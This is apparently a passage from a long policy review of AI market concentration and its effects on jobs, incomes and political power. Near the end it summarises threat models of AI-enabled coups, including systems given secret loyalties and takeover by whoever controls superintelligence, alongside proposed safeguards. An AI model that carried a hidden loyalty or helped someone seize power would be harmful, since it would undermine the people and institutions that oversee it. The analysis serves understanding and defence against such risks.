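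The chip industry became concentrated before governments restricted it. GlobalFoundries, one of the last few companies trying to make the most advanced chips, gave up in 2018 because it could not justify the cost. Nvidia dominated AI chips well before the American export controls of October 2022, which have since taken customers away from it. Restrictions do more to explain why China is behind. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and without them Chinese factories have struggled to make chips as good as TSMC's. China might not have caught up in seven years even with the machines, but it would surely be closer.

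Being shut out of the American chip market evidently matters less than talent, money and choice of methods. European companies could buy Nvidia's chips throughout this period, but none is among the leading developers. Amazon has its own chips and a huge cloud business, and faces no export controls, yet its best open-weight model is further behind the frontier than Moonshot's. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may have helped Moonshot and Amazon may not have tried as hard.

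For some Chinese companies, though, a shortage of chips has been a bigger constraint than a shortage of money. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. DeepSeek had the backing of a rich hedge fund, so this would not be true of every start-up. The controls probably account for a few months of the Chinese lag, and the 2026 rule could add a few more.

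In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) trace concentration in AI to the older markets that AI companies depend on: data, cloud computing, search engines, browsers and app stores. They argue that these markets became concentrated because Congress never regulated them. Some of that concentration did involve excluding rivals. In 2024 an American judge found that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, partly by paying to be the default on phones and browsers, and the court's 2025 order also banned exclusive deals for Google's AI app. This helps explain why Google has so much money and data to put into AI, but not the rise of Anthropic or OpenAI, which started without any of these businesses.

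Secrecy and the high cost of training both help explain the gap between the leading AI companies and everyone else, and their effects are difficult to separate. If Anthropic published Claude's parameters, any company with enough chips could offer the same model, so in one sense secrecy explains the whole gap. But Anthropic would then struggle to recover what it spent on training and might not build the next model, so the high cost of training is also a reason for secrecy. The effects of contract terms and refusals to supply rivals are easier to judge, and these measures seem to have made little difference to which companies lead.

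That could change if the leaders keep their best models internal. Competitors have caught up partly by studying, testing and distilling models that anyone could pay to use, and they could not do any of this with models kept internal.

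## Who has gained from AI so far, 2022–2026

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, AI has made some people much richer, given hundreds of millions a useful free tool, and perhaps made it harder for young people to find a first job. These effects might have been much the same if fifty companies of equal size had built AI. Judging the effects of concentration requires a comparison with a less concentrated AI industry, which no country has, so there is much better evidence about the effects of AI than about the effects of its concentration.

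### Users

Answers of the same quality have become much cheaper. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Customers' bills have not fallen as fast, because newer models generate much more text before answering. If the price per token drops by 90 percent and a model uses ten times as many tokens, the answer costs the same, though it is probably better.

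Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that only about 5 percent of users were paying. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, equal to about one in seven of the world's population and twelve times as many as in late 2023.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson (2025) estimated the value of generative AI to its American users in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*. They asked Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month, and the average was $98. With 82 million adult users, that comes to about $97 billion a year. The leading companies earned only about $7 billion from such products in the United States in 2024, so users apparently received most of the benefit. The estimate covers the value of having any generative AI at all, so a ChatGPT user who could switch to Gemini would lose much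 less than $98 a month if OpenAI closed.

Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 67 percent of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026. The share ranged from 64 percent of the smallest of these firms to 83 percent of those with 1,000 employees or more. Of the firms using it, 31 percent had already seen productivity gains. But they also find that firms do not expect to cut their selling prices significantly over the next three years, so much of what firms save may go to their owners or staff before it reaches customers.

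Concentration seems to have kept the price of chips high, but not the price of models, at least below the frontier, where many developers compete. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia had a gross margin of about 75 percent, so a chip that sold for $30,000 cost roughly $7,500 to make. If competition had cut the margin to 50 percent, the same chip would have sold for $15,000. This difference in price is probably the clearest cost of concentration to users so far. It may overstate their loss, because Nvidia also pays for its research out of that margin and might have designed worse chips if it had earned less.

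### Owners

Investors have gained mostly from rising share prices, since some of the leading companies still lose money. OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of its first day of trading in November 2026, the Associated Press reported. That is about 27 times what it was earning per year as of August. The price makes sense only if investors expect large profits later, which would be hard to earn if models became a cheap commodity. Investors may be counting on lasting market power or on a much bigger market, and they may be wrong. The shares fell below their offer price within a week, but by 4 December they stood about 45 percent above it.

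Some of these gains go to companies that already sold compute. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic.

Ordinary savers own a small part of these companies through pension and index funds. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own close to 90 percent of all household-held shares. If those shares rose in value by $1 trillion, households in the top tenth would gain about $68,000 each on average, and the rest about $840 each.

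### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

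Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10 percent in the other three. The most exposed occupations therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier, the gap was 15 percent.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent even in the most exposed occupations, so AI had not caused mass unemployment. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. Base pay shows no similar gap.

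Anthropic publishes data on whether people use Claude to automate a task, for example by asking for a finished report, or to complement their own work, for example by asking for comments on a draft. Young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where automation is more common, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use Claude as a complement. This difference is fairly direct evidence that AI contributed to the fall.

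Critics, including economists at Google, challenged the study soon after its first version appeared in August 2025, as Fortune (2026) reports. There are several other possible causes:

- Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which hurt industries that depend on borrowing or on investors' money. However, the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, and it remains when the study leaves out technology firms and computing jobs.
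- Remote work may make it less worthwhile to hire beginners, who need supervision. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports new research to that effect. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for remote work.
- Graduates may face a weak job market for reasons of their own. The gap shrinks when the study takes account of education. This is hard to interpret, because AI may be best at exactly the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach.

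Employment in more and less AI-exposed jobs had also diverged at times before ChatGPT existed, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is larger in ADP's data, which overrepresent big firms and exposed occupations, than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in their summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that estimates accounting for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method of calculation. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

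AI is probably part of the cause, but its share of the 19 percent is unknown. The study also cannot show whether concentration made any difference, because replacing a junior programmer with AI changes the figures by the same amount whether the company uses a free open-weight model or pays Anthropic.

### France and Canada

Hiring in France has changed in a similar way. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. By March 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hiring was down 28 percent from November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. This meant about 75,000 fewer permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds a year in the exposed occupations.

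But the number of young people leaving their jobs also fell, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. Suppose a company loses 200 employees a year and replaces them all. If 23 percent fewer leave, it needs only 154 replacements, so its hiring falls by 23 percent even though it employs as many people as before. Much of the fall in hiring could therefore come from people staying where they are. They may be staying because of a slow economy, or because AI has left them fewer jobs to move to. Companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

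The evidence that AI has reduced employment is weaker in Canada. A Statistics Canada study of November 2026 found that young people may have more trouble getting a job but that AI is not necessarily the reason, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Head Topics reports that hiring of young people also fell in occupations with little exposure to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI.

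Teenagers have had the most trouble finding work. Unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 19 was over 20 percent in mid-2026 (Royer and Tapp, *The Weakest Link*, 2026). AI probably doesn't explain most of their unemployment, because teenagers tend to work in shops and restaurants, where language models can do little of the job. Royer and Tapp confirm in their analysis for the Centre for the Study of Living Standards that a slowing economy is part of the cause.

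Still, the Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people have had a harder time finding work in occupations highly exposed to AI, while people already working in those occupations have lost or left jobs at about the same rate as other workers. This resembles the American pattern. The three countries' results are compatible if AI has reduced hiring for some office jobs and a weak economy has reduced hiring more widely.

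Company announcements are poor evidence of whether AI is causing job losses. DG Trésor, part of the French finance ministry, notes that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they made for other reasons.

### Productivity and the labour share

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth was at the low end of the range for the previous two years, but above the average of about 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. AI may have contributed to it, as may new machinery and the recovery from the pandemic.

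Workers are receiving a smaller share of what the economy produces. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half.

Pay can rise while labour's share of national income falls. If national income grows from 100 to 105 and pay grows from 50 to 52, labour's share falls from 50 to 49.5 percent. Wages eventually caught up in industrial Britain, so a few years' lag does not mean they never will.

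Most of the decline in pay's share of gross income also happened before generative AI. The share fell from around 58 percent in 1970 to about 53 percent by the mid-2010s. Some of the latest fall may be an accounting effect. Gross income includes the money companies set aside to replace worn-out equipment. AI chips lose value quickly, so spending more on data centres increases that amount and reduces pay's share.

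Computer programming gives a better hint of AI's effect. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, observes that employment in programming has fallen over the past two years while the industry's value added has trended upwards, in both France and the United States. One would expect this if AI were doing some of the work, but software companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, so some fall in employment was likely anyway.

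Older evidence suggests that concentration can lower the labour share. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, David Autor and colleagues (2020) found that the share fell most in American industries where a few firms had gained most of the sales. They attribute this largely to efficient firms that need few workers for each dollar of sales, rather than to firms that shut out rivals. The study covers the decades before ChatGPT. The profits of chip and cloud companies may explain some of the recent fall, but OpenAI's cannot, because it is not profitable.

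### Acemoglu's forecast of 2024

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu used a three-step calculation to predict that AI would have little effect on the American economy within ten years.

1. AI could do or help with about 20 percent of the work in the economy, and using it would pay in about 23 percent of those cases. That makes 4.6 percent of all work.
2. In those tasks AI would save 27 percent of labour costs. Labour is about 57 percent of the total cost, so the total saving is 15.4 percent.
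3. 4.6 percent of 15.4 percent is 0.7 percent, the gain in total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital).

GDP would rise slightly more than productivity, by about 1.1 percent according to BNP Paribas's summary, because higher productivity also encourages investment. Acemoglu then lowered his estimate of the productivity gain to about 0.55 percent because many of the remaining tasks would be harder for AI.

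The forecast's inputs now look out of date. The 27 percent saving came from experiments with models from 2022 and 2023, which could help someone draft a memo or answer a customer. By late 2026 the best models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day. If AI could do 40 percent of the work and using it were profitable for half of that work, the same method would give a gain of 3.1 percent with the same 27 percent saving per task. The forecast also left out any large effect of AI on scientific discovery.

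Acemoglu's forecast amounts to less than 0.1 percentage points a year, which is too small for national statistics to confirm or clearly refute. Productivity is growing about 0.6 points a year faster than it did before the pandemic. If AI caused a sixth of that difference for ten years, it would add 1 percent and exceed Acemoglu's figure. The forecast was therefore probably too low, although productivity growth of 2.1 percent is not a boom. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter, but Axios attributes part of that to investment in AI, and building a data centre adds to GDP before anyone has gained from using it.

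As of June 2026, Acemoglu still expected a gain of 0.55 percent and only about 5 percent of tasks to be profitably automated in the near term (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*).

### Compute and models in different countries

Few countries have much compute of their own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it identified, and China 15 percent. The New York Times reported in June 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialising in AI. A start-up in another country can rent chips over the internet, but it depends on a foreign company, and often on the American government, to keep the service running.

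Use of AI is much more widespread. Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, which put the United States 24th in the world. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64 percent. The figure was about 25 percent in richer countries as a group and 14 percent in poorer ones. People can evidently gain from AI without living where companies build it, though not equally.

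Price is one reason for the difference. ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month in 2025, about 0.3 percent of average income per person in the United States and 9 percent in India. That August, OpenAI launched an Indian plan for 399 rupees, less than $5, and in November it began offering the plan free for a year. Google offered its paid plan free to millions of Indian phone customers at about the same time. Competition was good for Indian users in the short run. The companies presumably hope to charge them once they have got used to a product.

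The best models are unavailable in some countries, including China and Russia, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services. Chinese users have good models of their own, which people in other countries can also download. The people worst off are therefore probably those in countries with neither legal access to American services nor the compute to run Chinese models.

Gaps may also widen between countries that have full access to AI. Banque de France (2026) finds that in the euro-area countries where firms have invested most in AI, firms also tend to plan the most future investment. In manufacturing and services, firms that use AI more intensively expect faster employment growth. AI may be helping them expand, or growing firms may simply be able to afford more of it.

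### Do a few companies steer AI towards replacing workers?

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson care more about what kind of AI companies build than how much. They think the industry builds too much "so-so automation", their term for AI that takes over a task a worker already does but saves little. For example, if a clinic pays a nurse $100 to do some paperwork, a program that does it for $95 replaces the nurse's labour and saves only $5. AI can also let workers do something new, such as a program that lets the nurse read scans that used to need a specialist, which gives patients a service they could not get before.

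They blame this partly on who makes the decisions. Johnson told Edwards that a "vision oligarchy" of perhaps ten people sets the technology's direction, and that Big Tech's leaders tend to design for highly educated people like themselves. Johnson wants AI that makes less educated workers more productive, because this narrows the gap between rich and poor. Acemoglu argues that today's largest AI companies are extractive, with concentrated ownership, influence over their regulators and a business that collects people's data and attention.

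There is good evidence that the AI companies want to automate work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines its goal as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In September 2025, Anthropic classed 77 percent of business use through its programming interface as automation, compared with about half of conversations in its app.

It is much less clear that concentration is the reason. The same model can write a report or comment on one, and the customer decides which. Employers will pay for software that cuts their wage bill however many suppliers they have. American tax law also encourages automation, since it taxes wages more heavily than equipment and software. New competitors such as Moonshot and DeepSeek build models for much the same programming tasks as Anthropic and OpenAI. Smaller projects, like those that Mozilla describes for Māori speakers and cassava farmers, pursue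 different uses, but they are too few to show what a less concentrated industry would build.

AI from a leading company can also help the workers Johnson has in mind. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer service agents who received an assistant based on an OpenAI model. With the assistant, the agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced gained the most.

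But AI can help each beginner and still leave beginners as a group worse off. Suppose a call centre gets 1,000 calls a day. If each agent handles 20, it needs 50 agents, and if AI raises that to 25, it needs only 40. It keeps all 50 only if calls rise to 1,250, perhaps because better service attracts more customers. Customer service is one of the occupations in which SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, reports that employment fell for young workers but held steady or grew for older ones. A tool can therefore complement the workers who have it and still reduce the number of jobs, which makes Acemoglu and Johnson's distinction harder to apply than it sounds. If AI did make many workers easy to replace, they might lose political leverage as well as income.

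### The economists' statement of July 2026

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, released a four-sentence statement calling for urgent preparation. Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes its warning that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks listed include large-scale job losses, and the opportunities include major gains in living standards. In the last sentence, which the MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reproduces, the signatories ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI "in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

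Acemoglu signed the statement a few weeks after repeating his forecast of tiny gains. These positions are compatible. The statement says only that AI "may" become radically more powerful, and someone can want to redirect a technology without expecting it to transform the economy soon. Johnson signed too. So did OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, according to Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action*.

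Executives of the leading AI companies and critics of those companies could sign the same text partly because it does not mention who owns or controls AI and proposes no specific policy. Some signatories went further in their own comments. Agrawal said that whether AI raises living standards or severely concentrates wealth depends on how people redesign their political and economic systems. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for "collective, democratic choices" and warned that relying on market forces could leave most citizens behind.

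## Political power when few control AI: arguments of 2021–2026

Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 model is about rulers who block a technology because they fear losing power. Most people who have written about AI recently have the opposite worry, that those who control it could use it to gain power, or that it could make rulers less dependent on everyone else. The older model is still useful for working out who might want to stop AI.

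### Whom does AI threaten?

AI companies are more like the newcomers in Acemoglu and Robinson's argument than the rulers, because they are developing AI as fast as they can. The argument applies better to governments and older businesses, or to AI companies once they are established.

In the model, governments have little reason to block a technology as valuable as AI may turn out to be. A ruler with a μ of 0.2 and a γ of 3 blocks a technology that raises output by 10 percent but allows one that raises it by 24 percent. Foreign rivalry also makes blocking less likely. The American and Chinese governments have promoted AI at home while restricting what the other country can get.

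However, the model assumes that citizens want the technology and give less support to a ruler who blocks it. If voters saw no benefit in AI, this ruler would lose no support by blocking it, and would allow it only if it raised output by at least about 43 percent. An elected government could therefore want to restrict AI even if it expected AI to make the country richer.

Older businesses and professions mostly stand to lose income, and they seek protection from whoever holds power. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with support from the state's association of social workers. The law protects therapists from cheap competition and may also protect patients from bad advice. That year, American dockworkers won a contract that limits automated machinery in ports. Comin and Hobijn's research suggests that such groups can delay a technology, particularly one only somewhat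 better than what it replaces.

Established AI companies would be unusual incumbents. Their power would come from AI, so better AI would not threaten it as factories threatened the power of the tsars. A cheap method that let anyone build a frontier model would threaten it, so one would expect these companies to welcome progress but restrict access to it. Their restrictions so far have made little difference to which companies lead, but the industry is young, and Venice's patricians also grew rich in a fairly open economy before they closed it to newcomers.

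### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed how a government may respond when an AI company tries to restrict how officials use its product. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that the law had not caught up with AI's surveillance capabilities.

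On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department. If the company did not agree within three days to supply Claude without the restrictions, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on non-military work.

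Two courts have since disagreed, though they applied different laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. It noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security just before declaring it a danger to national security. The Pentagon's second designation, under a 2018 law, stayed in force. A week after the ruling, the official Emil Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)).

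On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", though it did not doubt the company's good intentions. Anthropic cannot alter a version of Claude the Pentagon has already installed, but it shapes the behaviour of every new version through training. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same designation.

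Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The case was still open in November (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

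The Pentagon wanted AI from suppliers that set no conditions, and was not trying to block the technology. This is closer to the option, described in Acemoglu's Nobel lecture, of letting a technology in but keeping it in friendly hands. The political replacement effect fits only loosely, because nobody expected Anthropic to replace the government.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. An elected government does have a much better claim than a company to decide how its army fights. But the Pentagon could have bought AI from another company, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Punishing Anthropic went further than switching suppliers, because it also warned other suppliers not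 to refuse.

Concentration gave both the developers and the government power. Because there were only a few frontier developers, the government could not easily do without any of them, and it was still discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model after blacklisting the company. But a government that wanted to control frontier AI would also have only a few companies to coerce, so control could pass from a few firms to the state fairly quickly.

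### Automation and the vote

Anthropic could bargain with the Pentagon because it had something the Pentagon wanted. Ordinary people have also had some bargaining power, because rulers needed them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers and feared them as rebels. Several writers think AI could take away much of that power.

The argument builds on *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), in which Acemoglu and Robinson explain how ordinary people got the vote. They argue that elites shared power because they feared revolution and could not credibly promise to share money instead. Suppose serious unrest breaks out one year in ten, and the rich pay the poor 10 in such years and nothing in others. The poor then receive 1 a year on average, so if a revolution would bring them 3 a year, they have good reason to revolt while they can. The rich can prevent a revolution by granting the vote if it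 would bring the poor 4 a year in schools and poor relief.

In this theory, more frequent unrest can delay democracy. If unrest came every other year, the same payments would average 5 a year, and the rich could keep the vote to themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

There is decent evidence that fear of revolt helped widen the vote in Britain. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, studied the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which farm workers broke threshing machines and burned barns. They found that constituencies with more riots within 10 km were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament widened the vote the next year. But fear of revolt cannot explain every extension of the vote, since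 women won it in many countries without threatening a revolution. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that much of Britain's elite wanted a larger electorate because it would make politicians spend more on public services and less on favours.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, considered in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) whether automation could reverse the spread of democracy. Democracy was rare in large states for thousands of years and became common only in the past two centuries. If industrial economies made it common by making ordinary people more valuable and more dangerous to elites, automation could undo that change. Workers could not hurt owners by striking if machines did their jobs, and crowds would be less of a threat to a ruler with automated police.

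Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), with more emphasis on investment. If a government spends 10 on a child's education and later collects 15 more in taxes as a result, even a selfish ruler would fund the school. If AI does most jobs and education raises later taxes by only 3, a selfish ruler would close it. The US government currently depends heavily on people having jobs. In the 2024 financial year, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11 percent.

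Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, is more concerned about the middle class. Motors replaced muscle power, while the telegraph and its successors made it useful for large organisations to have many educated people processing information. Myerson suggests that the growth of this literate middle class helped democracy spread. AI could do that work and leave large organisations under the direction of fewer people. Myerson proposes taxing AI to subsidise education, and strengthening local political institutions.

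These arguments explain why elites might not grant the vote to people they did not need, but they do not show that elites could take it from people who already have it. Pensioners in rich democracies have little power to strike, yet they receive a large share of public spending, partly because they vote in large numbers. Voters who had lost their jobs could likewise demand a share of AI's profits. Pensioners are a favourable case, though, because most younger people expect to need a pension one day. Votes also protect people only while those in power respect elections, which may depend on whether officials and soldiers would resist an attempt to ignore one.

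### Are oil states a fair comparison?

Drago and Laine's title refers to the resource curse, the idea that oil and minerals make governments worse because rulers who can live off them don't need a productive population. Michael Ross tested one version in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that depended more on oil exports were less democratic than otherwise similar ones. Ross suggested their rulers used oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

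Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They pointed out that a country may have been undemocratic long before anyone found oil there, so it is better to compare each country with its own past. Using records going back as far as 1800, they found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

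In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the effect depends on who gets the money. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries until the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries. After that, oil did hold back democracy. This seems a reasonable way to reconcile the findings, although governments that took over their oil industries may already have differed from those that didn't.

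If Andersen and Ross are right, private ownership of AI may offer some protection against the curse. Taxing AI would help replace people's lost wages, but it would make the government dependent on very few taxpayers. A state that got most of its revenue from three companies would have to listen to them, but if it nationalised them, it would have much less need to listen to anyone.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it found its large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one. Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can overcome the curse. In Kuwait and Qatar, citizens receive generous public services but have limited political power. Their rulers evidently spend money on people whose labour they hardly need. Foreigners do most of the work and receive much less. So dependence on oil may do more harm to political rights than to citizens' incomes.

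AI differs from oil in ways that could make its effects better or worse. An oil state can sell to foreigners even if its own people are poor, while AI companies currently need customers in the countries where they operate. But every oil state still needs soldiers, police and officials, and advanced AI might be able to replace many of them.

### Losing influence without a coup

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) broaden the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, buy, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. If AI takes over these roles one by one, people could lose most of their influence even if each AI system does what its owner wants and nobody means to take power.

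Suppose a city replaces 500 clerks with AI, which saves money and gets residents their permits faster. But the city has lost 500 people who might have leaked or refused an unlawful order. A mayor who kept the clerks would have to charge higher taxes than neighbouring cities that used AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect the effects to reinforce one another. For example, companies enriched by AI could lobby for laws that favour it, and governments that depend on those companies would find it hard to refuse.

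Some of this seems likely, but the conclusion depends on people failing to respond. AI also gives ordinary people abilities that only the powerful used to have. A tenant with an AI lawyer may do better against a large landlord than one with no lawyer. People who own shares or receive a public income from AI would keep some economic power even without jobs. And if the loss is gradual, voters may have time to notice and reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition makes this difficult, since a country that insists on human workers and officials may fall behind others. That is a good answer for countries at war or close to it, but a weaker one for rich countries that could accept some inefficiency.

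The argument is hard to test today because governments still depend on human staff, and total employment was still growing at the American firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied. An early sign that it is correct might be a government that no longer loses votes, revenue or cooperation when large numbers of people lose their jobs.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) consider a faster, deliberate route in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed many people to cooperate. Soviet hardliners failed in August 1991 partly because some of their forces would not attack the Russian parliament and the crowd defending it. If a plot needs 50 commanders and each has a 95 percent chance of going along, the chance that all of them do is about 8 percent. With five commanders, it is about 77 percent.

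Davidson and colleagues worry that AI could replace the people who might refuse to help someone seize power. They think the risk is greatest when AI systems obey an individual leader instead of the law, when someone has secretly given them a different loyalty, or when only a few people have access to the most capable systems. Either a head of state or a company executive could benefit.

They suggest designing AI systems to refuse to help with a coup no matter who asks, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to similar capabilities. The Pentagon dispute suggests how difficult the first could be. A company that can make a military AI refuse unlawful orders is a safeguard against the government, but it also has some of the veto power that Hegseth objected to. Legislatures could set such limits, so that neither the company nor the executive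 decides alone.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the main dangers of very fast progress. It proposes spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. It adds that some agreements to share power will work only if people make them early. Two companies that each think they have an even chance of winning might agree to share control, but a company that has already won has little reason to.

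One reply is that armies and intelligence services often divide authority on purpose, so replacing some commanders may not be enough. Another is that opponents of a coup would have AI too, including open-weight models, though open models would protect them less if companies kept much stronger ones for internal use. Wide access also makes it easier to misuse AI for weapons or cyberattacks, and nobody has a good measure of which danger is greater.

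In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing other people's reasons. They ranked the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks. They also put the chance of it causing a catastrophe within five years at more than 10 percent, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risk.

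This does not mean that they saw a 10 percent chance of dictatorship, because the survey's definition of catastrophe included not only authoritarian lock-in but also a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. Investors would have lost more than $100 billion if Anthropic's share price had fallen 10 percent after its first day of trading. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that the percentages summarise beliefs rather than measured frequencies. The ranking is probably more informative than the percentages.

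### Democratic control and the freedom to experiment

The economist Joshua Gans debated the control of AI with Acemoglu on Twitter in October 2026. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) reproduces seven questions Acemoglu posted, along with Gans's replies.

Acemoglu argues that if AI is going to transform everyone's life, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He lists four reasons people give for leaving it to experts and companies:

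- Polarised democracies make poor decisions.
- Most citizens do not understand AI well enough.
- Competition between laboratories, or between the United States and China, will push AI in a good direction.
- Today's AI leaders are ethical enough to trust within that competition.

He finds much of this unconvincing. On polarisation, for instance, he answers that societies can overcome it and that great challenges sometimes bring them together.

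Gans agrees that AI reflects the choices of the people who build it. When a developer decides which answers to reward in training, the preferences of its staff affect everyone who uses the model. Gans cites the historian Jill Lepore's complaint that Anthropic wrote a "constitution" for its AI without a public convention.

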